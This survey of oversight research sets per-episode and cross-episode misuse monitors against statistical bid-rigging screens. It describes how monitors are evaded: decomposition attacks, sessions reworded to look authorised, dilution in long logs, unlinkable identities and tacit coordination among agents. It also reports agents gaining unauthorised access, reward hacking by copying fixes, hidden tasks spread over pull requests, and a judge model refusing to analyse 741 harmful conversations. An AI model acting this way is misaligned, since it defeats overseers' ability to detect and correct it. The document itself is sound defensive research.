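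The pipeline changed little. The monitor that sees prompts moved to a newer model, Opus 4.8, while ai.rud.is lists the same sampling rates as in April and the same human review of about 50 records a week. Roughly half of the text from the common agent programs reached the prompt monitor at some point.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, disputes the step from repeated attempts to detection. Staff already see and tolerate some misbehavior, such as agents working around obstacles, and thezvi doubts that the dangerous kind would look distinct from it. This objection applies even when every attempt is flagged, because somebody still has to recognize that the flag matters. On sandbagging, thezvi agrees that deliberate underperformance would probably be caught over time, but is less confident about a model that simply lacks the motivation to do some tasks well.

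METR also reviewed the misalignment section, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it does not independently test the pipeline's detection rates.

Events that summer tested the premise about coverage in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. The search missed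 a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. As thezvi points out, Anthropic had noticed none of the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

None of these was a plan split across episodes, and a good monitor could have caught them by reading the right transcript. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that its pipeline did not cover most evaluations, so the delay is evidence of missing coverage rather than of a flaw in judging episodes one at a time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

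Anthropic then applied this approach at a much larger scale, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million that this first pass selected. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. But investigators knew what sign to look for, and a single transcript was enough to show it. If a plan is split across transcripts that each look normal, there may be no such sign to search for.

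### Monitors that follow a conversation step by step

A plan split within one conversation is easier to catch, because all the steps are in the same record. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) studies this case. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks covering question answering, image generation and work by agents, with harmful goals broken into subtasks that look benign. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

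The monitor is a separate, fairly small language model. After each request, it judges all the requests so far together (s₁, s₂, …, sₜ at step t). It can stop the conversation as soon as the requests begin to suggest a harmful goal. Stopping early matters for misuse because a person who has obtained most of the pieces may not need the rest from the same model.

With a carefully written prompt, the best small monitor stopped 93% of the attacks, more than o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did in the same role. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that it cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The monitor remained effective when they mixed unrelated requests into the sequences to hide the goal. These results strongly support the view that a better reading of each episode is enough, because the monitor succeeded on individually harmless requests and was cheap enough to run during the conversation.

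The monitor's advantage comes from seeing the whole sequence of requests, which a single conversation provides automatically and in the right order. If a person puts each request in a new conversation, the monitor can only judge each one in isolation. Isak and Dressman found that the model's own refusals also tend to be weakest on isolated requests.

Joining all of a customer's conversations into one long sequence would restore some of the missing information, but monitoring that sequence would be a much harder test than DecomposedHarm. The few relevant requests might lie among thousands of unrelated ones, sent by different employees over several months. Monitoring would also take more computation. A monitor that rereads the full sequence after each of t requests reads t(t + 1)/2 requests in total, which is 55 for a ten-request conversation and about 50 million for a history of 10,000 requests.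 Reusing earlier processing or keeping a summary would reduce this, though a summary may omit a harmless-looking detail that later matters. If the person uses several accounts, the provider must first work out which accounts' requests belong in the sequence.

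## The view that related episodes must be read together

A monitor can judge each episode correctly and still miss a plan whose steps all look ordinary. Some researchers conclude that monitors must judge several episodes together. Such a monitor has to find the few related episodes among many unrelated ones and then recognize the plan they form. Four systems published in April and May 2026 attempt at least part of this. They differ mainly in when they examine the episodes and in how much of the record reaches the person or model that makes the decision.

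### Grouping requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that can refuse a request while the user waits for an answer. A language model first reads the request, along with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A per-episode monitor would stop there. This one also converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then takes these steps:

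1. It compares the new embedding e with the center c of every existing cluster, which is a running summary of the embeddings already in that cluster. It picks the cluster with the highest similarity, ⟨e, c⟩.
2. If even the highest similarity falls below a threshold, it opens a new cluster for the request. Otherwise it adds the request to the nearest cluster and adjusts the center.
3. It stores the text and its score in the cluster's buffer, discards duplicates and sorts the entries by suspicion.
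4. If the request is fairly suspicious on its own, or the cluster has built up enough evidence from different sessions, a second model reads the request with the cluster's top entries and allows or refuses it. All other requests go ahead.

A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores total more than a set threshold and k earlier entries each exceed a minimum score. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monitor reviews any single request that reaches 0.8 and any cluster whose top three scores total more than 1.2. In the ransom example, the encryption script might score 0.3, the page naming a price 0.6 and the recovery instructions 0.4. None reaches 0.8, but they total 1.3, so the second model reads all three. This works only if the embeddings put the three requests in the same cluster,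 which is plausible here because they all concern encrypted files.

Clustering reduces computation because the monitor compares each new request only with the cluster centers, not with every stored transcript. If a provider had a million transcripts in 2,000 clusters, each request would need 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the transcripts would involve about 500 billion pairs. The second model's work also stays small because it reads only the most suspicious entries, however large the cluster becomes.

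The saving disappears if the number of clusters grows nearly as fast as the number of transcripts, and the similarity threshold affects how fast it grows. A strict threshold produces many small clusters, which take longer to search and may divide one campaign among them. A loose threshold produces large clusters that mix an attacker's requests with those of many innocent customers. Brown and colleagues tuned the threshold on separate data and merged clusters that kept attracting the same requests. They also let the monitor draw evidence from several related clusters, so it could still connect the parts of a campaign split between two neighboring clusters.

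Under its instructions, the second model must first decide whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and treat repetition across sessions as the stronger sign. It should refuse if several sessions together form a coherent attack, or if one request contains a concrete attack step within work that is already suspicious. It should not refuse merely because people mention security flaws. The model could still refuse a security engineer partly because of what strangers in the same cluster asked for. The instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

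### Results on simulated traffic

To create the test attacks, one model split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking programming tasks and gave them to fresh instances of another model. Brown and colleagues hid 50 of these attacks among public records of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test with five different samples of background traffic. The per-episode and cross-episode monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, for every judgment.

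| Benign traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10 times | Per-episode | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Cross-episode | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Per-episode | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-episode | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Per-episode | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Cross-episode | 85.0% | 4.30% |

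When background traffic was 100 times the attack traffic, reading episodes together caught about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns at the same refusal rate. When it caught 85% of them, it refused fewer than half as many innocent conversations. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows when background traffic grows very large, but the gap in the table is similar at 10 times and 100 times. Recall is lower at 100 times partly because the thresholds were stricter, as the 85% result shows, and partly because heavier traffic makes the task harder.

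The per-episode monitor refused at least one request in more than half of the campaigns, and one refusal was enough to count the whole campaign as caught. This is a better result than the argument for pooling might suggest, and it supports the view that some step of a plan usually looks suspicious. The case for the cross-episode monitor is that it can catch campaigns the per-episode monitor misses, and that catching them any other way would mean refusing more innocent requests.

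At 100 times background, the cross-episode monitor also acted sooner and caught more campaigns. In the slowest detections, it let about 25 harmful steps through, compared with 37 for the per-episode monitor, but 25 steps could still be most of an intrusion. The check added little delay for about 99% of requests because the second model read only a small fraction of them.

Judging when a plan turns harmful is hard even when every step is in one record. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on single conversations. They counted a warning as timely only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling split requests from innocent conversations, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and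 0.5 is chance. But all the monitors were poor at giving their first warning in that interval. A monitor that reads across episodes as they happen has the same difficulty, and it also receives the relevant steps mixed with other people's work.

### Searching stored traces

Investigators working from stored records can search for longer, because no user is waiting. Stein and colleagues designed Meerkat for such searches. It looks for witnesses, the sets of traces that break a safety rule together, and first clusters the traces by similarity to narrow the search. An AI agent then searches the clusters, opens traces that look promising and uses what it finds to decide where to look next. If it found the encryption script in the ransom example, it could look for a page that mentions the same key file. A monitor that applies one fixed calculation to each cluster can't use what it finds to direct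 its search.

Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on misuse campaigns, sabotage and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score instead of doing the task). It also found cheating on an established benchmark, which is valuable evidence because the researchers had not planted the cheating. But when harmless traces outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to one, Meerkat's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was low in absolute terms, so people would have to check its findings before acting on them.

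More computation raised the share of successful runs from 10% to 50%. If repeated runs succeeded independently, four runs would have a 94% chance of at least one success at the higher rate and a 34% chance at the lower one. The runs probably aren't independent, since a trace that misleads the agent once may do so again. Each extra run can also add false leads.

Meerkat finds misbehavior after it has happened, so it is better suited to a company checking its own agents for sabotage than to stopping a customer's ransom scheme. With sabotage, staff may still be able to find and remove the damage.

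### Why a longer record can make detection worse

A simpler approach is to put all the sessions in order and ask one model to read them. Today's models can read very long texts, and this reader has strictly more information than one that sees a single session. Azarafrooz compared both of these readers with a third, which sees only a short list of the messages that stand out most.

His benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 54 scenarios, each made up of many sessions with one or a few agents. An attack occurs in 26 of the scenarios, each of a different type, and 14 contain only ordinary work. The other 14 are innocent but resemble an attack, for example because a long run of routine approvals ends with a request for one more. Every scenario has a written policy on what the agent may do. For instance, a customer-support agent may answer questions about orders but may not reveal internal systems.

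Azarafrooz tested each approach on two versions of the attacks. In the original version, at least one session in every attack looked wrong on its own. For the second, a stronger model reworded the suspicious sessions to look like approved work but kept details such as file paths and web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the judgments.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on attack-like innocent work |
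|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The short list | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

When the attacks were reworded, judging the full log lost nearly half of its recall and ended up slightly behind judging sessions one by one. But the two approaches caught different attacks. The rewording completely hid 12 attacks from the session-by-session judge. Judging the full log caught five of them, in which telltale details such as a user identifier or software package name appeared in several sessions. It also missed six attacks that the session-by-session judge still caught.

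Length alone doesn't explain those misses, because even the longest log took up less than 15% of the model's input limit. Azarafrooz gives two other reasons. The model accepted the description of the reworded sessions as authorized work. And when most of a log read like a series of approved jobs, the model treated the few remaining oddities as noise, an effect he calls dilution. Dilution doesn't affect a judge that reads a suspicious session by itself.

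Tests of an AI agent pursuing its own hidden task gave a similar result. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread such a task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). Monitors that were just given more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of growing suspicion caught it. This is close to the test missing from Anthropic's memory-file experiment, where each harmful change could be seen within one episode. The two results suggest that oversight needs a good way to select and accumulate evidence as well as access to more episodes.

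### Choosing what to keep

The short list in CSTM-Bench holds at most 50 entries. To decide what belongs on it, the system first generates examples of requests that the agent's policy permits and converts them into embeddings. It then measures how far each new message lies from those examples:

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the embedding of the new message, μ is the average embedding of the permitted examples, and Σ describes how much those examples vary in each direction. A difference counts for more if permitted requests seldom vary in that way. The system sets a threshold τ that 90% of the permitted examples score below, ignores any message under it, and gives each message above it a weight of s(x) − τ. If the list grows past 50 entries, the system merges two similar ones and keeps the text of the one with more weight. Finally, the judging model reads the original texts in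 order of weight.

On the reworded attacks, the short list caught seven scenarios that the full log missed, and the full log caught one that the short list missed. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so the difference is only suggestive. The 95% confidence intervals for recall are also wide, at roughly 54% to 86% for the short list and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz says the results should be read as directional and notes that he tested only one family of models and did not refine the prompts. He works for the company Intrinsec AI and also tested a commercial version of the list but left those results out of the paper.

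The benchmark is also a weaker test of the 50-entry limit than it appears. Its attack scenarios contain between 22 and 40 messages each, so the list could have held every message. In these scenarios, the advantage must come from ignoring the messages below the threshold, from the order of the rest, or from the different instructions the judging model received with the list. Azarafrooz acknowledges that he did not separate the effect of the instructions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that filtering out ordinary messages helps, but it can't show whether 50 entries would be enough for a customer who sends thousands of messages.

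An earlier experiment did force a choice. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also with Davis Brown as first author, describes a detector that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones. It kept up to 30 prompts from histories of 10 to 400. This improved detection, and the method retained some precision even when harmless prompts greatly outnumbered harmful ones. Because the detector selects prompts by their individual scores, it would discard a step that looked completely ordinary. It also keeps a separate record for each user, so it can't connect steps taken under different accounts.

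CSTM-Bench includes an attack in which several agents coordinate tacitly. It went undetected with both the full log and the short list, in both versions. Azarafrooz says the short list failed because the evidence lies in the relationship between the agents' actions, which no selection of user messages can preserve. Instances of one model that coordinate only by reasoning alike would probably create the same difficulty.

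### Comparing groups of traces

All of these systems need some idea of what counts as suspicious. A reviewer may not have one in advance, and a model can misjudge a harmful action because the action is so common. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which agents were supposed to fix software faults. Some agents instead found the correct fix in the project's version history and copied it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was shown such an action, it classified it as a routine step. It identified the problem only after it was given a report that explained the loophole.

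Their tool compares groups of traces, such as runs by different models on the same tasks or by one model on different tasks. A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose, and leaves out details of the particular project. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and arranges them on a two-dimensional map. It then estimates how densely each group fills every part of the map and calculates

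Δ(p) = f(p) − average of the other groups' densities at p,

where f(p) is the density of the group under study at point p. A high value means that this group does something unusually often. A person examines a few actions from that area and decides whether they are harmful, since the difference may only reflect another way of working.

In this way Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite deleted code. The version history still contained the original code, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was reading it noticeably often. After the maintainers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. On three sets of records totaling over 63,000 actions, the tool's suggested order put a confirmed problem among the first four actions on average, which required 6 to 23 times less reviewing than picking actions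 at random.

Once a reviewer knew about the loophole, a single action was enough to recognize its use. Hodoscope therefore helped by showing reviewers what to look for, and a per-episode monitor could then look for it. But examples from Hodoscope did not always improve such a monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six of them to the instructions of several model judges and measured how much reward hacking each judge caught at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4.1 improved from 36% to 44%, while GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning at length, fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks.

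Comparing groups seems promising for additive harms, where an agent does the same small thing many times. A company could compare a model's actions in safety research with its actions in other research and look for habits that appear mainly in the first group. The method has little chance of finding the ransom scheme, because a plan of two or three different actions creates no dense area on the map. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behavior confined to very few traces may not form a visible cluster, and that behavior equally common in every group would not stand out either.

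### Simulated attacks and older models

Most of the campaigns in these experiments came from the researchers' own software. Brown and colleagues took their background traffic from public datasets, which consist mostly of programming and web tasks, whereas a real provider's customers ask for almost anything. More varied traffic could make the attack requests easier to isolate, or it could include many more requests from security professionals whose honest work resembles an attack. Their policy also forbade hacking exercises, solely for the purposes of the experiment, and the results might change under a policy that forbids only real intrusions.

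The attacks may be unrealistic too. A single program generated all the campaigns in Brown and colleagues' main experiment, and recurring phrasing might make the pieces unusually easy to group. In CSTM-Bench, a language model wrote both the attacks and the innocent sessions. Meerkat and Hodoscope found unplanted cases on real benchmarks, which partly addresses this concern, but those cases involved agents cheating on tests rather than people hiding a plan. A convincing test would measure how many campaigns missed by a provider's ordinary monitors can be found in its pooled records. It would also need an independent way to identify campaigns that both methods missed.

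The models in these tests are also less capable than current ones, and a stronger model might be less affected by dilution in a long record. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In its experiments, a judge model read full transcripts of conversations among several models and tried to identify the harmful messages that had been placed in them. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 conversations that it answered, but refused to analyze the other 741.

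Those results show that current models can recognize a harmful combination when given all its parts. However, the messages were in one shared conversation, so the judge did not have to find related episodes among many unrelated ones. A provider would also have to deal with refusals, because a judge that declines to assess 29% of harmful conversations leaves them unchecked unless another model reads them. Attackers can also use stronger models to make each step more convincing.

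### Campaigns with little in common

Brown and colleagues' monitor groups requests by content, so it doesn't need information about who owns an account. They argue that the parts of a campaign share features because they serve the same goal. If an attacker works on one target through ten accounts, all ten may mention the same software or the same kind of flaw. In a two-month exercise, six people tried to defeat the monitor. As related activity built up across sessions, it flagged more requests, even when the attackers changed accounts.

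Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied an attacker who sends requests under new identities that the provider can't link, then combines the answers elsewhere. They tested ten monitoring policies under strict limits on refusals, including a cap of 0.5% on refusals of unrelated background traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many requests, including one that had an exact map of which operation each request performed. Knowing what a request does helps little when innocent customers often ask for the same thing and nothing shows which requests belong together.

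This conflicts less with Brown and colleagues' results than it seems to. Sun and colleagues found that a useful defense was possible when requests came in persistent groups that a monitor could recognize. Shared content can create such groups if it is unusual enough. The ransom scheme's key file is a good link because hardly anyone else would mention it, unlike a request to write a login page, which thousands of people make. The recorded cases suggest that many real campaigns leave an unusual link behind, since Anthropic connected fraudulent accounts through shared infrastructure and OpenAI found its agents' transcripts by searching for one address. But investigators are more likely to discover campaigns with such links, so the links are probably less common than these cases suggest.

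Grouping by content also depends on how the monitor represents text. Two requests about the same task can use different words, so their embeddings may end up in different clusters. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by embedding summaries of what the agent was trying to do instead of the raw text. Without the summaries, a reviewer using their tool on one set of records would have reached the first confirmed problem after about 31 actions instead of three.

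Summaries of this kind suit repeated behavior better than stepwise plans. Writing a script and designing a web page are different intentions, so the summaries might make the two parts of the ransom scheme look less similar. They would also remove the name of the key file, which is the best evidence that the parts belong together. To catch both kinds of harm, a monitor would probably need one index of intentions and another of specific details such as file names and addresses. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested that combination.

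### Privacy and cost

The records a cross-episode monitor needs can be very sensitive, especially when agents write software. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for recording how coding agents work, points out that transcripts contain source code, file paths and prompts that may include passwords or confidential business information. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second model reads extracts from several customers' conversations at once. A provider could automate this step so no employee sees the text, but it would still be using one customer's words to decide whether to serve another.

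*Tracing the Messy Middle* recommends that developers choose whether to take part, that companies limit how long they keep raw transcripts, and that published totals cover enough people to protect each individual. These rules are meant for measuring productivity, and some of them don't work for detecting misuse. An attacker would not agree to take part, and an investigation has to identify particular accounts. Storage limits can still apply, but they make detection harder. A provider that deletes records after 30 days can't connect two steps taken 40 days apart unless it keeps some trace of the first.

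A provider could keep less than the full text. Isak and Dressman's detector stores only a list of the attack components each user's sessions have produced, which reveals far less about the user. But the list can include only components that somebody thought of in advance. If investigators later learn of a new type of attack, they can search saved transcripts for it, but they can't recover details the list left out.

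The compute needed for pooling depends mostly on how often a capable model has to read the evidence. Brown and colleagues keep it low by sending only a small share of requests to the second model, though every request still needs a score and an embedding. A short list saves less compute than its length suggests if its order keeps changing, because models can reuse earlier work only on the text before the first change. In CSTM-Bench, on average only 44% of the list stayed in place from one check to the next. Azarafrooz includes this measure in his overall score, which ranks the full log above the short list on both versions of the attacks, even though the short list caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. The full log automatically gets the maximum stability score because it has no list to reorder, and the overall score ignores how much more text the model has to read.

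## The view that agents should be screened the way authorities screen bids

Competition authorities look for cartels in records that contain little more than firms' names and bids, since they seldom have the conversations in which the firms agreed on those bids. Supporters of this view want to oversee AI agents in a similar way. An overseer would test the results of many episodes, such as errors, scores and running times, for patterns that honest work would rarely produce, rather than read related episodes together. This would also reduce the privacy problem, because an error count reveals much less about a customer than a transcript does.

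### How firms rig a tender

In a sealed-bid tender, a buyer describes a job, firms submit prices without seeing each other's, and the lowest bid normally wins. Firms rig the tender by agreeing beforehand who will win. The others then stay out or submit cover bids, which are meant to lose but make the tender look competitive. The chosen firm can charge more than it could if its rivals were trying to win.

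*Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (Imhof, 2017) describes an unusually thorough cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino. From January 1999 to March 2005, every road-building firm there took part, and they rigged every road contract. The firms met weekly to share out the work under a written agreement, taking into account each firm's spare capacity, location and specialization. After choosing a winner they settled its price, and any firm that had calculated a lower price raised its bid. The agreement required firms to be able to justify each item of a cover bid, meaning a bid intended to lose. When the cartel ended, prices fell by 25–30%.

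An official opening one of these tenders would have found several carefully calculated bids, one of them a few percent below the rest. Honest firms can produce the same result if one of them has an idle crew or a depot near the site. But in Ticino the pattern stayed the same even as the winner changed. Imhof points out that an innocent explanation would require every winner to have a clear and similar cost advantage each time it won.

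He makes the pattern visible by rescaling the bids in each tender, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

b̂ = (b − b_min) / (b_max − b_min).

Each tender that two given firms both entered then gives one point on a square, with one firm's rescaled bid on each axis. If firms compete, the points should spread over the whole square, including the corner where both bids are low. During the cartel, that corner was almost empty for every firm, but points appeared there after the cartel collapsed.

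### Losing bids that ignore costs

A firm that loses an honest tender was still trying to win, so its bid should reflect its costs, whereas a cover bid only has to be high enough to lose. *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Porter and Zona, 1993) used this difference to study highway contracts in New York State.

Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, explains their method in detail. The data covered 116 auctions from 1979 to 1985. A court had already convicted one of the firms of rigging an earlier contract, and prosecutors had named four others as conspirators without charging them. Porter and Zona compared these five with the remaining firms, using the equation

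log(b_it) = α_t + βX_it + ε_it.

Here b_it is firm i's bid in auction t, and α_t captures whatever made that contract expensive for every firm. X_it contains measures related to the firm's own costs, such as its backlog of work, its capacity and whether its headquarters were nearby. ε_it is the unexplained part of the bid. The equation gave sensible results for the unsuspected firms, but the suspected firms' bids had no significant relationship to how much of their capacity was in use. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that β was the same for both groups.

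A second test uses only the order of the bids. If r₁ is the lowest bidder, r₂ the next and so on, the probability of the observed order is

P = ∏ᵢ [exp(βZ_rᵢ) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(βZ_rⱼ)],

where Z contains each firm's cost measures. The formula selects the lowest bidder from all the firms, then the second-lowest from those left, and continues to the end. If every bid is honest, the same β should explain both who bid lowest and how the others ranked. Porter and Zona estimated β from the lowest bids alone and again from the order of the higher ones. The two estimates did not differ significantly for the unsuspected firms but clearly differed for the suspected ones. This fits a scheme in which one member bids seriously and the others submit phony higher bids.

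Porter and Zona knew which firms to suspect, but an authority screening a new market usually doesn't. Bajari and Ye (2003) proposed two tests that need no list of suspects. They begin with a bid equation for each firm, which in simplified form is

b_it / E_t = β₀ + β_i x_it + ε_it,

where E_t is the engineers' cost estimate for the job. The measures in x_it include the firm's distance from the site, how much of its capacity is in use, and how close its nearest rival is.

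The first test is for independence. Once the equation has accounted for public information about costs, one firm's unexpectedly high bid should not help predict another's, so the correlation between ε_i and ε_j should be zero. The second is for exchangeability, which means that if two honest firms swapped locations and workloads, their expected bids would swap too (β_i = β_j). Collusion can violate this, because a firm that has agreed not to compete with another may stop responding to that rival's costs.

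Bajari and Ye applied the tests to 138 road-sealing contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. By Harrington's account, 23 pairs of firms had met often enough to test, and four of them failed the independence test at the 5% level. About one pair would fail by chance if all the firms were honest. Three of the four pairs met at most two or three times a year, which seemed too seldom to make collusion worthwhile. The remaining pair was firms 2 and 4, while the exchangeability test picked out firms 2 and 5. In the late 1980s, before these data begin, a bid-rigging case involving firm 2 had led to a prison sentence, and firms 4 and 5 had paid damages for colluding with firm 2. This history makes the result more credible, though it doesn't prove that the firms were colluding again.

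Both tests need detailed data about each firm, which an authority may struggle to collect without alerting the cartel. The tests can also miss collusion. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) cites work on Ticino in which such tests failed to identify many of the colluding pairs.

### Screens that use only the bids

Simpler screens summarize how the bids in one tender are spread. In the table, n is the number of bids, b̄ is their average and s is their standard deviation. b₁ and b₂ are the lowest and second-lowest bids, and s_losing is the standard deviation of all the bids except the lowest.

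| Screen | Formula | Expected effect of rigging |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | s / b̄ | Falls |
| Kurtosis | [n(n+1) / ((n−1)(n−2)(n−3))] Σ((bᵢ − b̄)/s)⁴ − 3(n−1)² / ((n−2)(n−3)) | Rises |
| Skewness | [n / ((n−1)(n−2))] Σ((bᵢ − b̄)/s)³ | Becomes negative |
| Relative distance | (b₂ − b₁) / s_losing | Rises above 1 |

Imhof and Wallimann et al. both print the last part of the kurtosis formula with (n−1)³. This appears to be a misprint, because it would make every value negative, and Imhof reports positive values.

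Imhof gives several reasons to expect these effects. Cartel members raise the low bids but can't raise the high ones much without making the buyer suspicious, so the bids move closer together. Firms that intend to lose also don't want to look expensive, and they save effort by basing their bids on the winner's price. The cartel leaves a gap between the chosen winner's bid and the cover bids to make sure the right firm gets the job. The losing bids therefore cluster together, with one lower bid separate from them, which produces high kurtosis and negative skewness.

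The following two tenders are invented, with bids in thousands of francs. In the competitive one, the bids are 100, 104, 109, 115 and 122. Their average is 110 and their standard deviation is 8.7, so the coefficient of variation is 8.7/110, or 8.0%. The gap between the two lowest bids is 4 and the standard deviation of the losing bids is 7.8, so the relative distance is 4/7.8, or 0.5. In the rigged tender, the bids are 125, 130, 131, 132 and 134. Their average is 130.4 and their standard deviation is 3.4, so the coefficient of variation is 2.6%. The gap is 5 and the standard deviation of the losing bids is 1.7, so the relative distance is 2.9. The runner-up is 4% above the winner in both tenders, and the relative distance is higher in the rigged one mainly because its losing bids are closer together.

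These numbers are close to the typical values that Imhof found in Ticino.

| Screen | Invented competitive tender | Invented rigged tender | Ticino median during the cartel | Ticino median afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient of variation | 8.0% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Kurtosis | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Skewness | 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative distance | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

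Individual tenders vary widely around these medians, so one low coefficient of variation is weak evidence. The change in Ticino was convincing because it affected most tenders at once when the agreement began and reversed when the agreement ended. The screens also don't measure the general level of prices, so if a cartel multiplied every honest bid by 1.2, all four values would stay the same.

Authorities have opened cases on evidence like this. Wallimann and colleagues report that the Swiss Competition Commission began investigating road builders in the See-Gaster region in 2013, mainly because of a statistical analysis of bids. The commission eventually found that eight firms had taken part and fined the cartel more than 5 million francs. The analysis had missed two of the eight, one because it had not bid in the tenders the analysis covered and the other because it took part in too few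 suspicious ones. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) describes a Brazilian system, Cérebro, that also compares the wording of bids and the hidden data in the submitted files. Brazil's competition authority opened its first case based on the system in 2018.

### Cartels that include only some bidders

The screens work less well if honest outsiders also bid. If an outsider adds a bid of 150 to the invented rigged tender, the coefficient of variation rises from 2.6% to 6.4% and the relative distance falls from 2.9 to 0.6. An earlier Swiss method flagged tenders with a coefficient of variation below 6% and a relative distance above 1, so it would flag this tender without the outsider's bid but miss it with the bid included.

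Wallimann and colleagues deal with this by calculating each screen for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender. Six bids form 20 groups of three and 15 groups of four. Some of these groups leave out the outsider. In the example, the four cover bids have a coefficient of variation of 1.3%, the lowest of any group of four. In the competitive tender, the lowest value for any four bids is 6.1%.

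The researchers then record the minimum, maximum, mean and median of each screen across the groups. In one set of real Swiss tenders with outsiders, the median coefficient of variation for all bids was 6.8% in rigged tenders and 8.5% in competitive ones. For the minimum across groups of four, the medians were 2.3% and 4.5%, a much clearer separation. A tender with more bids has more groups, so it is more likely to contain four similar bids by chance. A minimum is therefore most informative when compared with the minimums of tenders of about the same size.

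Choosing thresholds by hand is impractical with so many values for each tender. Wallimann and colleagues instead use a random forest, a machine-learning method that learns from past tenders that investigators have identified as rigged or competitive. The forest contains 1,000 decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as whether a particular screen is below 3%. Each tree learns from a different random sample of tenders, and each question can use only a random selection of the screens. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the forest classifies a new tender by majority vote. Adding the group values made this method more accurate on tenders with outsiders.

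Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, reduced the same idea to a single decision tree that a purchasing manager can follow by hand. They used it, along with more complex models, to screen 1,818 Swiss railway tenders in which nobody knew of a cartel. This is closer to an overseer's position than a test on convicted cartels is, but without known cases the screening can't show how many of the flags were right.

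Other methods pool evidence from several tenders. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, pick three firms, find every tender in which all three took part, and calculate the screens from those three firms' bids alone. They summarize the results across the tenders, then repeat the process for other groups of three. This identifies suspicious groups of firms instead of suspicious tenders. It is the nearest equivalent in procurement to linking episodes, although tenders name the bidders.

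Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, link the tenders themselves. The strength of the link between tenders i and j is

e_ij = (|C_i ∩ C_j| / |C_i ∪ C_j|) × exp(−(t_i − t_j)² / λ).

The first factor is the share of all bidders across the two tenders who bid on both. If each tender has five bidders and four are the same, it equals 4/6. The second factor shrinks as the time between the tenders grows, at a rate λ that the model learns. Strongly linked tenders then influence each other's classification, so one unusual tender doesn't necessarily clear a cartel.

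Imhof and colleagues used data from 13 markets in seven countries to test how well a model trained on some markets works on others. Rigging changed the spread of bids in similar ways in 12 of the markets, but had no clear effect on it in the US milk market, where the model performed poorly.

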